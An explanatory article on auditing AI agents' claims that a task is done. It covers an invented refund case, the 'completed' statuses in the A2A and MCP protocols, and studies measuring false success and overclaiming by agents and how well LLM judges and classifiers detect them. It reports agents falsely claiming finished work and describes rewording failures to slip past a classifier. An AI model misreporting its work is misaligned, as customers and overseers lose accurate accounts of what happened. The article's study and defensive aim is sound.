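# Who says the task is done: auditing and attributing completion claims in AI agent systems with several components

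## Who can say that an agent's task is done

An AI agent is a language model that software calls repeatedly so that the model can act as well as write, for example by looking up an order, editing a file or sending a payment. Most tasks end with the agent reporting to the user that it has booked the flight or fixed the bug, and this report can be false. Auditing the report means comparing it with evidence of what happened. Attributing it means finding out which part of the system made it. Both are harder when the agent has several parts, because each part can report that the work is finished and most have information about only some of it.

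A completion claim is any statement, status field or record indicating that a task, or part of one, is finished. It can be a sentence in a chat window or the word "completed" in a database column that customers never see.

### The components

A component is any separate part of an agent system that can act or report, whether a model, a tool, ordinary software or a human contractor. The model at the centre produces only text, so it acts by writing requests for tools, which are functions that look something up or change something in another system. The runtime, which engineers also call the harness or scaffold, is the software that calls the model, executes its tool requests, feeds the results back and stores logs and status.

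Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, gives an example in which a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model requests a test run and gets back three failures. It reads two files, edits one and requests the tests again, and this time they pass. It then writes "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." The run ends because this message contains no tool request. The runtime then issues a result message, which consists of the model's sentence plus figures for cost and usage.

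OpenAI's *Running agents* describes the same rule for a rival kit, whose loop returns a result once the model gives a final answer with no more tool work. The kit's reference pages define an output as final if it is text of the desired type and contains no tool calls. In both designs, then, the form of the model's last output decides when a run is over. Such a runtime can usefully distinguish a normal ending from a crash, an exhausted budget or a turn limit. But Anthropic arguably goes too far in telling developers that a field in the result message shows "whether the task succeeded or hit a limit". The field shows that the loop ended without an error, which doesn't establish that a bug is fixed unless the developer has attached a check at that point (the kit allows this through functions that run when the agent finishes).

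In larger systems, a model called the orchestrator divides a task among subagents and reports to the user. A subagent is a model instance that does its part of the task and reports back to the orchestrator. In Anthropic's kit, a subagent normally starts without the orchestrator's conversation, and the orchestrator passes down only a written instruction. According to Anthropic's guide to subagents, only the subagent's final message comes back, without the tool calls or their results. Designers want this because a subagent can then read dozens of files without filling up the orchestrator's limited context, but it means the orchestrator receives a summary instead of the evidence.

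The evidence usually survives in the trace, which is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one run. Anthropic's runtime keeps subagents' traces in separate files, so an auditor who opens only the main conversation sees little more than the orchestrator saw.

### An invented example: the $240 refund

In an invented example, an online shop rents a support agent from a vendor. A customer has returned a coffee machine and asks for a $240 refund. The orchestrator finds that the refund is due, copies a payment reference from one of the customer's older orders, and delegates the refund to a subagent with that reference and the amount. The subagent calls the payment service, which returns "accepted, queued", and reports "refund issued". The orchestrator tells the customer that the shop has refunded the $240, the runtime stores "completed", and the vendor's billing system counts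 one success. That night the payment service processes its queue and rejects the refund because the reference does not match the payment. The rejection is recorded in the payment database, which no component checks, and the customer never gets the money.

Something like "done" appears at five places in this chain, and the information behind it differs each time.

| Component | Output | Information available at that moment |
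|---|---|---|
| Payment service | "accepted, queued" | A request in the right format. No attempt yet to move money. |
| Refund subagent | "refund issued" | The reply "accepted, queued" and nothing later. |
| Orchestrator | Tells the customer that the shop has refunded $240 | The subagent's two words. |
| Runtime | "completed" | The orchestrator's last message contained no tool call. The payment service's reply is in the logs, but no rule compares it with the message. |
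| Billing system | One success | The status "completed". |

The payment service's reply was accurate. It was about the request, and a careful reader would not take it as a claim that the refund was complete. The meaning changed one step later, when the subagent changed "queued" to "issued". The subagent could have passed the reply on word for word, or checked the payment's status later if it had a tool for that.

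The orchestrator was in a worse position to judge because it never saw the reply, although it could have asked the subagent to quote it or, with access to the payment database, checked there itself. There is some evidence that real orchestrators skip this step. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a review in which another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, assessed a draft of the card. According to the review, internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Anthropic calls the review broadly reasonable and plans to analyse such settings in future. The review gives no rate, so it is evidence that this happens but shows little about how often.

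The runtime records "completed" when the orchestrator sends a message with no tool call, even if the task has failed. If the orchestrator had written that it could not arrange the refund and that the customer should telephone, the runtime would still have stored "completed", and a billing system that reads only the status would have counted a success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found a real case of this problem in AppWorld, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which agents use apps for email, payments and shopping. Each agent is supposed to write "success" or "fail" in a status field when it finishes. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, and Advani excluded them because their status field carried no information about the result.

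A subagent's run status does little to establish that its task is done, because it only concerns whether the subagent ran to its end. When the orchestrator in Anthropic's kit starts a subagent in the background, which is the default, the runtime returns "async_launched", and the report arrives in a later turn. When the orchestrator waits, it gets "completed" together with the report, even if the subagent reported a refund that does not exist. The guide to subagents also describes a mark for partial output from a subagent that reached its turn limit.

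An auditor who opens the shop's records the next morning finds four that agree: the subagent's report, the message to the customer, the runtime's status and the vendor's bill. Their agreement doesn't corroborate the claim, because none of them adds a new check of the payment. The message to the customer is based entirely on the subagent's report, and the runtime's status and the vendor's bill are based on the fact that the orchestrator stopped calling tools.

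### Four questions about one refund

This case raises four questions that are easy to confuse: whether the claim is true, who made it first, whose action caused the refund to fail, and who must answer to the customer.

The payment database settles whether the claim is true. The environment state is what holds in the systems that an agent acts on, and here it includes no refund. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers who test agents, also separates the claim from the state. An agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide's sample test for a refund agent requires a refund with the status "processed", and also checks the tool calls and the agent's manner towards the customer. In the invented case, the refund condition fails in the afternoon, when the payment is still in the queue, and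 again the next day. Had the reference been right, the condition would have failed in the afternoon and held the next day, with the subagent's report unchanged. Auditors therefore have to state when they checked the database.

Claim attribution is establishing which component first made a completion claim and which ones passed it on. The subagent's trace shows that the subagent first claimed that the customer has the money back, and that the orchestrator passed the claim on. Someone who read only the chat with the customer would attribute the claim to the orchestrator, since it first appears in public there, and someone who saw only the payment service's "accepted" might blame the payment service, which never made the claim.

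Failure attribution is establishing which component's action, at which step, caused a task to fail. The refund failed because the orchestrator copied the wrong payment reference into its instruction before the subagent started. This attribution is open to dispute, since the subagent might have compared the reference with the order, and the payment service could have validated it before accepting the request. Still, the refund would have gone through with the right reference, and nobody would have noticed the subagent's loose wording. Correcting only the subagent's report would not have prevented the failure, although the customer would have been told only that the refund was in the queue.

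Advani points out that existing methods for locating an agent's error generally start from a run already known to have failed. The shop's records show this run as a success, so no one will look for the wrong reference unless somebody first compares the claim with the payment database.

In the example, the shop, which sold the machine and owes the $240, must answer to the customer. The customer has no dealings with the subagent or the vendor. Who must answer to the customer depends on contracts and law, so a trace cannot settle it. But the shop may want to recover the money from the vendor, and the trace then matters as evidence.

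That gives four different answers: the claim is false, the subagent made it first, the orchestrator caused the failure and the shop must answer for it. Mixing them up leads to the wrong repair. If the vendor blames the subagent for the failure because it wrote the false sentence, it may only change the subagent to report queued payments as "queued". Customers then get accurate messages, but they still get no refund when the orchestrator picks up an old reference. If the vendor fixes only the copying of references, refunds go through until the payment service rejects one for another reason, and the subagent still reports that refund as issued.

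### False success, overclaim and honest failure

False success is a completion claim that the state of the environment contradicts, so checking for it means looking in the system that the agent was supposed to change. In one of Advani's examples, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has refunded $686 to a card, but the database has no record of the refund.

In an honest failure, the task also fails, but the agent admits that it could not do it or hands the customer to a human. Identifying this case again requires checking the environment state to confirm the failure and reading what the agent reported. Telling the two kinds of failure apart matters because a customer who hears of the failure can do something about it.

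An overclaim is a report of work that the agent's own transcript shows was not done, whether or not the result is correct. AI companies and evaluators already used the word more loosely. This definition follows *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), which gives the example of an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened. An overclaim can be identified by checking the report against the transcript, without guessing whether the agent meant to deceive. The paper distinguishes overclaims, which conflict with records already in the agent's context, from hallucinations, which are false statements checked against the input or knowledge of the world.

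Neither fault is rare. Advani classed 36% of failed runs on a customer-service benchmark as false successes, and Smyth and colleagues found an explicit false claim of full coverage in 53% of incomplete file reviews.

The refund case shows how the two definitions differ. The subagent's "refund issued" is a false success because there is no refund. It is probably also an overclaim, which Smyth and colleagues define to include any asserted "level of completion" that evidence in the agent's context contradicts. The subagent's context contained the word "queued", although a generous reader could take "issued" to mean that the subagent had sent the request. If the subagent had written that it had confirmed the payment with the payment service, but had made no such call, that would clearly be an overclaim, even if the money had arrived.

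The orchestrator's message to the customer is also a false success, but by the same definition it is not an overclaim, because nothing in the orchestrator's context contradicted it. The only report it had received was the subagent's claim to have issued the refund. An auditor who compares each component's statements only with that component's own trace would pass the orchestrator and might never check the payment database.

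It also matters whose trace the auditor uses. When an agent in the file-review experiments delegated to subagents, Smyth and colleagues added the subagents' reading to the record of the run and counted a file as touched if any of them had seen a line unique to it. This is fair for their purpose, since it credits the system with all the work its parts did. But to attribute a claim, the auditor needs separate traces. In a merged trace of the refund, "accepted, queued" and the message to the customer are in one record, so the orchestrator appears to have contradicted a reply it never received.

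## The "completed" status in the A2A and MCP protocols

In the refund example, one vendor runs all the models, so its engineers can read every trace. In other products, the components belong to different companies, and the information one company's software receives about another's work depends on a protocol, an agreed format for messages between programs. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate a task to another whose internals it cannot access. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a model to tools.

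Both protocols have a status called "completed", but an auditor can't rely on it in either protocol to mean that the task succeeded. A2A defines the status as success, but its definitions don't specify how to establish that a task succeeded. The current version of MCP gives the status to any long-running tool call that returned a result, even if the result reports an error.

### What an A2A client learns about a task

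Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), dates the freeze of version 1.0 to 12 March 2026. One aim of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is to let agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools.

The delegating agent, called the client, can read the other agent's card, a file that describes what that agent offers and how to reach it, and can send it a message. After that, as Ghumare explains, the client has a task number and sees the task's successive states. It does not learn which model does the work, which tools the model calls or what they return. An orchestrator in Anthropic's kit receives little more, but the subagent's trace is in a file that the company running both can open. In A2A, the trace stays with the company that runs the other agent, and the protocol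 has no method for requesting it.

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the version 1 definitions, lists nine task states. Four are terminal, meaning the task ends there.

| State | Meaning | Terminal? |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has acknowledged the task. | No |
| Working | The agent is processing the task. | No |
| Input required | The agent needs something more from the user. | No |
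| Authentication required | The agent needs credentials to proceed. | No |
| Completed | The task has finished successfully. | Yes |
| Failed | The task has finished with an error. | Yes |
| Canceled | The task ended early through cancellation. | Yes |
| Rejected | The agent has decided not to do the task, at the start or later. | Yes |
| Unspecified | The state is unknown. | No |

An agent that cannot arrange a refund can therefore report this honestly by ending the task as "failed" or "rejected" instead of "completed". But the remote side alone chooses the state, so the client has to accept it or check the outcome itself.

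The client receives a status with a state, an optional message and a timestamp. The task can also include artifacts, which are its outputs, and the messages exchanged by the two sides. The task has no dedicated field for evidence, although an agent could put a transaction number in an artifact or in the free-form metadata. An agent can sign its card cryptographically, but Google Cloud's reference has no signature field for a task's status.

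The protocol also limits claim attribution. Each message identifies its sender only as client or agent, and "agent" covers everything on the remote side, including its models, its runtime and any subagents. The client can therefore attribute a claim to the remote agent as a whole but not to a component inside it. A server may also answer a simple request with a plain message instead of creating a task, which leaves the client with text but no task status.

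Once a task is in a terminal state, a client gets an error if it tries to subscribe to further updates or send the task another message. This matters for the refund, which the payment service rejects hours after the subagent has reported. If that report was "completed", the client will not learn of the rejection through that task.

### How a runtime decides that a run is over

Ghumare's guide contains a working server, cut down from the A2A project's "hello world" sample in Python. The server handles each request in five steps.

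1. It takes the existing task, or creates one from the client's message, and sends it to the client.
2. It sends the status "working" with the text "Processing...".
3. It passes the client's text to the agent and waits for the reply.
4. It sends the reply as an artifact with the name "result".
5. It sends the status "completed" with the text "Done!".

The code never examines the reply, so "I could not arrange the refund" would still be followed by "completed", as in the shop's own runtime. Only a crash would prevent this, because an exception in step 3 would stop the code before step 5.

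This sample is weak evidence about production systems. It is meant to show the order of the messages, and its agent only says hello, so there is no outcome to verify. But developers start from samples, and a refund server that kept this structure would report every refund as completed. The fix is to look up the refund before step 5, then send "failed" if the payment service has rejected it or stay at "working" while the request is queued.

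The sample also shows how a status and a report can have different authors. The model writes the text in the artifact, but the runtime sends "completed" and "Done!" on its own. A client that receives both under the label "agent" could easily attribute the claim of success to the model.

Agent frameworks, the kits developers use to build such systems, have similar rules. The documentation for the Strands Agents framework describes a component that runs its agents behind an A2A server. The task moves to "failed" if the agent raises an exception, and to "input required" if it returns with interrupts. An agent that falsely reports a refund in a well-formed sentence triggers neither rule. As in the kits from Anthropic and OpenAI, the runtime treats the run as over based on the form of the agent's output.

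A framework can also let a model decide when the task is done. A developer can instruct the model to write an agreed stop phrase when it judges the work finished, and the runtime ends the run when that phrase appears. Microsoft's Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs several specialised agents, uses a more formal version. As the work proceeds, the orchestrator updates a progress ledger by answering a fixed set of questions, including whether the team has satisfied the request.

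A model's answer to that question is at least about the goal, which a returned function call is not. But the answer depends on the information the model has. In the refund example, an orchestrator with a progress ledger would have read "refund issued" and answered yes. Some agents give the same answer regardless of the result, like those in AppWorld that wrote "success" every time they finished. So with a stop phrase or a ledger, a model makes the completion claim instead of the runtime, but neither one reads the payment database unless the developer adds a check.

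### MCP Tasks and the meaning of "failed"

The server in an MCP connection offers tools, such as a function that requests a refund. The messages follow JSON-RPC, a general convention for calls between programs, in which the answer to a request is either a result or an error. A JSON-RPC error means that the call itself failed, for instance because of an invalid parameter or an internal fault in the server. A tool that runs but can't complete the requested action normally returns a result with the isError flag set to true. The statuses of Tasks make sense only if the reader knows both of these ways to report a failure.

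Tasks are for calls that take a long time. The server alone decides whether a call becomes a task. If it does, the server returns a task number at once, and the client asks for the status at intervals until the result is ready. The extension's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, defines five statuses.

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| working | The server is processing the request. |
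| input_required | The server needs an answer from the client before it can go on. |
| completed | The request has produced a result. This includes results with isError: true. |
| failed | A JSON-RPC error occurred. Servers must not use this status for other errors. |
| cancelled | The request ended through cancellation before completion. |

In one of the specification's examples, a task has the status "completed" even though its result is the text "Failed to process request: invalid input" with isError set to true. In a companion example, the status is "failed" because the server hit another service's rate limit and returned a JSON-RPC error. The status depends partly on how the developer wrote the server, since the same rate limit would have produced "completed" if the server had caught the problem and returned it as a tool result.

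The rule makes sound engineering sense because a task only delays the answer to a request, and the Model Context Protocol requires that the client eventually receive exactly what the original request would have returned. A tool call that reports "invalid input" would have returned a result, so the delayed answer is also a result. The client's software uses the status to decide whether to read the result field or the error field. The rule also separates problems by which component can deal with them. The runtime may be able to handle a JSON-RPC error by retrying, whereas the model has to read "invalid input" to correct its request.

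A "completed" status establishes only that the server processed the request, not that the goal was achieved. The server can process a request that the tool refuses, so the reader has to check isError separately to find out whether the tool reported an error. Even isError: false shows only that the server's developer did not count the result as an error. The refund can still fail that night, so the reader has to check the payment database to find out whether the customer has the $240.

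The official wording makes it easier to mistake "completed" for success. The specification defines the status as a request that "completed successfully", and only the next sentence adds that it includes tool errors. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the project's overview for developers, defines it as "The operation finished", which is closer to the actual rule.

A task marked "failed" or "cancelled" may still be running or may even have succeeded. Each task can have a lifetime, after which the specification allows the server to mark it as failed and delete it, even if the underlying work is still going on. The server may also ignore a cancellation request. A support agent that sees either status and simply requests the refund again might pay the customer twice, so it needs to check the environment state in these cases too.

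### The opposite rule in the version of November 2025

MCP introduced tasks as an experimental feature in its version of 25 November 2025. Under that version, a task whose tool result had `isError: true` counted as "failed". The call that returned "invalid input" would therefore have been marked "failed" then, but is marked "completed" under the current version.

Chang and McCaffrey's *Tasks Extension* (2026) proposed the redesign on 27 April 2026 on behalf of the MCP project's Agents Working Group, moving Tasks from the core protocol to an official extension. The proposal now has the status "Final", which it reached on 15 May according to mcpkit's *Tasks Tutorial*, which documents the reference implementation. The matching version of the core protocol became final on 28 July, according to Daniel Vaughan's *MCP 2026-07-28 Final Specification Ships* (2026). A month later, Vaswani's *Handle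 long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (2026) described the same rule on tool errors as current. The rule is therefore no longer just a proposal, although the extension's website still publishes the specification at a draft address, and Chang and McCaffrey expect the extension to evolve before it returns to the core.

They justify the new rule in one sentence, saying that it keeps protocol faults strongly separate from other faults. Their longer discussion of motives concerns other problems, such as a fragile procedure for agreeing on support and a method that forced clients to hold a connection open. But the November rule was also awkward, because a client could see the status "failed", ask for the result and receive a formally successful JSON-RPC response containing the tool's error. Under the present rule, the status and the form of the response match.

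That consistency has a drawback for anyone who uses the status to monitor work. Under the November rule, a count of "failed" tasks included refunds that a tool had refused. The present rule excludes them, so the failure rate on a dashboard can drop after an upgrade even though the tools perform exactly as before. Developers could overlook this because the proposal's list of technical differences from the November version covers a removed method, a removed parameter and the old declarations of support, but not the changed meaning of "completed". A company that compares results across the upgrade should count isError as well as the status.

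### The rejected refund in both protocols

The effect on the hypothetical refund depends on whether the developer ends the task when the payment service first replies or when the outcome arrives that night.

The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) overview recommends that a server wrapping a system that queues its work create a task when the job starts and resolve it when the job completes. In the refund example, the server starts waiting at "accepted, queued" and reports a result only after the payment service has processed its queue. The table compares this with a task that ends too early and includes the two corresponding cases for A2A.

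| Arrangement | Afternoon, refund in the queue | Next morning, refund rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: the agent replies "refund issued" at once, and the server follows the sample code | completed | completed |
| A2A: the server waits for the outcome and checks it | working | failed |
| MCP: the task ends when the payment service accepts the request | completed, isError: false | completed, isError: false |
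| MCP, November 2025 rule: the task ends when the queue has run | working | failed |
| MCP, present rule: the task ends when the queue has run | working | completed, isError: true |

In MCP, a task that ends when the payment service accepts the request is the dangerous one. Its status is accurate as a record of the request, and so is its flag, but neither will change the next day because "completed" is terminal. The present rule on tool errors does no harm here, and the November rule would not have helped, because the tool had no error to report that afternoon.

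Waiting for the outcome gives better information but requires more from the system. The example tasks in the MCP specification have a lifetime of up to an hour, so a server that copied that figure could drop the refund task before the queue runs (a server may set a longer lifetime or no limit). The client has to keep the task ID and continue polling after the orchestrator's conversation with the customer has ended. In A2A, the remote agent can instead send an update to a web address the client registered earlier, without keeping a connection open. In either case, some component must be ready to contact the customer when the rejection arrives. Meanwhile, the "working" status lets the orchestrator accurately tell the customer in the afternoon that the refund is in the queue.

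Many systems will use both protocols at once. Ghumare expects an agent behind an A2A server to call MCP servers for its own tools. Suppose the shop's orchestrator delegates the refund to another company's agent through A2A, and this agent requests it through an MCP server that waits for the queue. At night the MCP task ends as "completed" with isError: true and a text about the wrong payment reference. The remote agent then replies to its runtime that the refund did not go through. If the runtime follows the sample code, it sends the reply as an artifact and marks the A2A task as "completed".

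A billing system that reads only the task state will count the task as a success, even though the artifact reports the rejection. If the remote agent's model misreports the rejection as "refund issued", the shop can't detect the error even by reading the artifact carefully, because the isError flag is in a trace that belongs to the other company. The shop then has to check with the payment service directly or have a contract that lets it see the trace.

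## False reports of success on tau2-bench and AppWorld

A shop can check one report of a refund by asking the payment service, but measuring how often agents' reports are false takes a benchmark, where software can read the environment state after every run and compare it with the agent's claim. In a June 2026 workshop paper, Advani made this comparison for 9,876 customer-service conversations and 1,879 runs in which agents used everyday apps. Advani worked alone and reused others' published runs, so the results depend on how the two benchmarks grade a run and on how Advani classified the agents' claims.

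### How Advani established the outcome and the claim

The customer-service runs come from tau2-bench, which Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *τ²-Bench*. One model plays the agent of an airline, an online shop or a phone company, and another plays the customer. When the conversation ends, software gives the run a reward of 1 or 0. In airline and retail tasks it compares the database with the state the task calls for, and some tasks also require the agent to give the customer certain information.

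Advani took the runs of eight models from the public leaderboard, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were current around the start of 2026. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and Advani searched the agent's last message in each for two sets of phrases. The first set signals a claim of success, such as "successfully", "has been" and "you're all set". The second signals an admission or a handover, such as "I cannot", "shall I proceed" or a transfer to a human. Advani counted a run as a false success if the message had phrases from only the first set (616 runs), as an honest failure if it had phrases from only the second (753), and as ambiguous if it had both or neither (361).

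Human annotators who checked 200 unambiguous runs agreed with these labels in 91.5% of cases. However, the phrases show only that the agent claimed to have completed something. For example, a customer may want to cancel two bookings. If the agent cancels only one and truthfully says that it "has been cancelled", the run fails because of the other booking, and the phrase search counts it as a false success. The annotators saw the whole conversation and could correct such a case, but most of the 616 labels come from the search alone.

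The benchmark's answer keys also contain errors. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, warns of known problems in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong keys and contradictory policies. *SABER* (2025) re-audited the airline and retail tasks and released a corrected set. The *𝜏³-Bench* announcement from Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, describes later fixes to incorrect expected actions in all three domains. When a key is wrong, an agent can complete a task correctly and report it truthfully, and the result will still be counted as a false success. This probably happened in some of Advani's 616 cases.

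In AppWorld, the agent's claim is its final status, so there are no messages to interpret. AppWorld imitates nine apps, such as Gmail, Venmo and Amazon, and according to *ProST* (2025) it checks the final database against hand-written conditions. Excluding the two agent designs that always wrote "success", 1,879 failed runs had a status, and that status was "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%). The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all from the GPT-4o generation, so this figure doesn't show how often a current model would make the same false claim.

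### How common the false reports were

The last column of this table follows from the others. It gives false successes as a share of all conversations.

| tau2-bench domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success, share of failures | Honest failure | Ambiguous | False success, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | about 10% |
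| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 0.4% |

(Elsewhere in the paper Advani gives slightly different shares for airline and retail, up to 52%.)

The share of failures reported as successes is useful to researchers, but a customer who reads "your refund has been issued" doesn't know whether the run failed, and needs to know how often such claims are false. On AppWorld, the two remaining designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and Advani's counts imply that about 71% of those entries were false. On tau2-bench, around 7% of success claims were false, assuming that nearly all successful conversations also ended with a claim of success. Because the rate varies so much between systems, a shop can only find out how reliable its own agent's claims are by checking a sample against the payment database.

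The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely between models. On tau2-bench it was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Advani found that in its false successes, Qwen3-Max-Thinking argued that the requested action should have worked and then claimed that it had, without checking the database. Since this is one model, it shows only that longer reasoning doesn't guarantee a check.

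False success was most common on the easiest AppWorld tasks, where agents claimed success in 88% of failures, compared with 70% on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made an average of 23 calls to the apps, while agents that admitted failure made 37. Many agents apparently stopped early because the task looked simple.

### The low figure in telecom

The 3% rate of false success in telecom would matter a great deal if one could reproduce it elsewhere. Advani suggests that the rate was low because a second party, the simulated customer, could see the state. The telecom customer has a simulated phone and 30 tools for reading or changing its settings, while the airline and retail customers have no tools. When an agent says the mobile data is fixed, the telecom customer may have just checked the phone and found no connection.

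Advani offers this as a hypothesis, and one domain with 15 false successes is too little evidence to confirm it. Telecom differs from the other domains in several ways. Its tasks are repairs, not refunds or bookings, and Barres and colleagues grade them only by conditions on the final state. Their simulated customer also makes errors in only 16% of telecom conversations, compared with 40% in the original retail domain. A customer who misstates a request can make a run fail even though the agent truthfully reports what it did.

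Advani's search phrases may also work less well in telecom. Several of them mention refunds, orders or reservations, and a message such as "your mobile data is working again" matches none of the phrases, so it would count as ambiguous. But this can't explain the whole difference, because even if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success, the share would rise to only 21%, less than half the airline figure.

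A better test would give the airline's simulated customer a tool for looking up the reservation and change nothing else. Even a positive result would only partly help the customer with the coffee machine, because a customer who checked a bank account during the conversation would not see the refund, whether or not the payment service rejected it that night.

### What LLM judges get wrong

Companies can't compare every conversation with a database by hand, so many use an LLM judge, a language model that reads a trace or report and decides whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on about 300 tau2-bench conversations. Each judge answered yes or no and gave its confidence, which Advani turned into a suspicion score.

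Advani measures the judges by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.64, and most results were between 0.48 and 0.58. Telling the judges to check the tool calls against a list or to go through the conversation turn by turn hardly helped. Sonnet scored 0.63 when Advani gave it the benchmark's own task description, with the list of expected actions.

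Advani attributes the judges' errors to their reliance on confident closing language. To test this, Advani compared their ratings of false successes and honest failures. All of these runs had failed, so a perfect judge would rate both groups alike and score 0.5. The judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30, so they usually rated a failed run as more complete when the agent had claimed success. This supports the explanation, but closing language can't account for all of the errors. Sonnet reached its 0.64 without the closing message and 0.58 with it, so removing the message left most of the problem in place. Some errors are also hard to see in a conversation. If the agent books the wrong flight, the tool reports success and the closing message accurately describes the booking.

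The AppWorld test of judges is much weaker evidence. Advani asked three judges whether the agent had completed its task in each of 200 runs. All 200 were failures, half with the status "success" and half with "fail". The best AUROC was 0.54, but a judge that correctly answered no every time, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5.

Newer judges given itemised criteria do better. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 judged agents' work against such criteria and agreed with human judges on 96% of 941 decisions. That figure measures agreement with human judgement of the same work, not with the state of a database. Agreement on single items also overstates agreement on whole tasks. In *OpenComputer* (2026), which tests agents that operate desktop software, an LLM judge agreed with people on 92% of checklist items but on only 95 of 120 complete tasks. A program that read the application's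 state agreed with people on 113 of the 120.

One could also give the judge tools to inspect the environment itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four such judges on five datasets. Each judge assessed a run three times, then three more times with a false note in its instructions saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the initially correct verdicts. In one example, the judge queried a database, confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, and still marked the run as failed. In at least two thirds of these reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert.

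False notes of failure did more damage than false notes of success on four of the five datasets, and a note in the middle of the trace had about half the effect of one in the instructions. Still, a judge of the refund would see something similar to a note of success: the subagent's "refund issued" and perhaps the runtime's "completed". Brown and colleagues didn't test such statuses. It would be safer to leave them out of the judge's instructions and, where possible, have a program compare the refund record with the claim.

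### Classifiers as a first filter

Advani also trained much simpler classifiers to separate false from true successes. They count words and word pairs in a conversation, give more weight to rare ones, and learn from labelled examples which ones go with false success. On tasks absent from the training data, they reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, about the same as a small neural network that Advani trained for the purpose. They take about a millisecond per decision on an ordinary processor, while a call to an LLM judge takes about four seconds.

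The classifiers don't read the database either. Their most useful features are phrases such as "has been", "successfully" and "refund of", the same words that Advani thinks mislead the judges. But a judge treats confident wording as a sign of success, while a classifier learns from graded runs how each phrase relates to the outcome.

That explanation has a weakness, because Advani used the same phrases to find the false successes in the first place. Every false success contains at least one of them, but a true success may not, so a classifier could score well partly by detecting those phrases. When Advani checked for this, removing the 30 most useful features barely changed the score, and a classifier that wasn't given the closing message scored 0.92 instead of 0.93. But scores that high appear only where the training and test data share tasks, which also lets a classifier learn which tasks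 agents tend to fail. Comparing false successes only with true successes that use the same phrases would be a cleaner test.

The AppWorld classifier scored 0.95 at predicting, from the sequence of calls, whether a failed run had the status "success" or "fail". This prediction is less useful because an auditor can read the status field directly.

A shop would want to know how many false reports a reviewer would find. In Advani's test data, about 70 of every 1,000 conversations were false successes and the rest were true successes. If the classifier ranks the 1,000 from most to least suspicious and a person reviews the top of the list, the published rates give these results.

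| Conversations reviewed | False successes found | False successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 34 | 14 |
| 100 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| 200 | 62 | 8 | 138 |

Reviewing 100 conversations at random would turn up about seven false reports of success, so the filter saves a lot of work. It would be a poor basis for automatic decisions, since half of the 100 flagged conversations are fine and 20 customers are still waiting for something that won't come. Advani therefore recommends using it for triage, to choose which conversations a person reviews first, and checking the environment directly where the stakes are high.

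The table is probably too optimistic for new kinds of request. Its three rows imply an AUROC of about 0.9, but the classifier reached only 0.83 on new tasks, compared with 0.94 when training and test data shared tasks. The 1,000 conversations also include no failures that the agent admitted, and real traffic would contain some.

Advani says that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of review, but the two figures come from different mixes of conversations. Nearly half of the judge's test set were false successes, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the set could have found only about 22% of them. The actual judge found 13%. With the same error rates on the mix in the table, it would flag about 80 conversations to find nine false successes, whereas the classifier finds 36 in its first 50. The classifier's advantage therefore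 seems real, although the judge's error rates are very uncertain because they come from only about 20 flagged conversations.

A shop can't just buy a classifier trained on airline conversations. When Advani trained on airline and tested on retail, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83, while a more complex one got worse. Training on conversations by 2024 models and testing on the newer ones gave 0.73, but transfer to a new model in familiar domains reached about 0.9. Someone therefore has to check at least a hundred or so of the shop's own conversations against its records before the classifier is useful, and repeat this as products and models change. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a monitor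 that needs only trusted successful runs for calibration, so the shop wouldn't have to look for failures.

Changes in wording can also defeat the filter. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the last message of 50 honest failures as a confident claim of success, which turned them into false successes by the paper's definition. The classifier flagged only ten of the 50.

### Correct results by improper steps

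Two other studies look at runs in which the environment state is right. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examines whether agents reached that state by proper steps. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents that had correctly finished a task declared it finished.

| | The agent reports success | The agent reports failure or nothing |
|---|---|---|
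| The state is right | True success, by proper or improper steps (Cao and colleagues) | Finished but not declared (Chen and colleagues) |
| The state is wrong | False success (Advani) | Honest failure, or a run that stops without a report |

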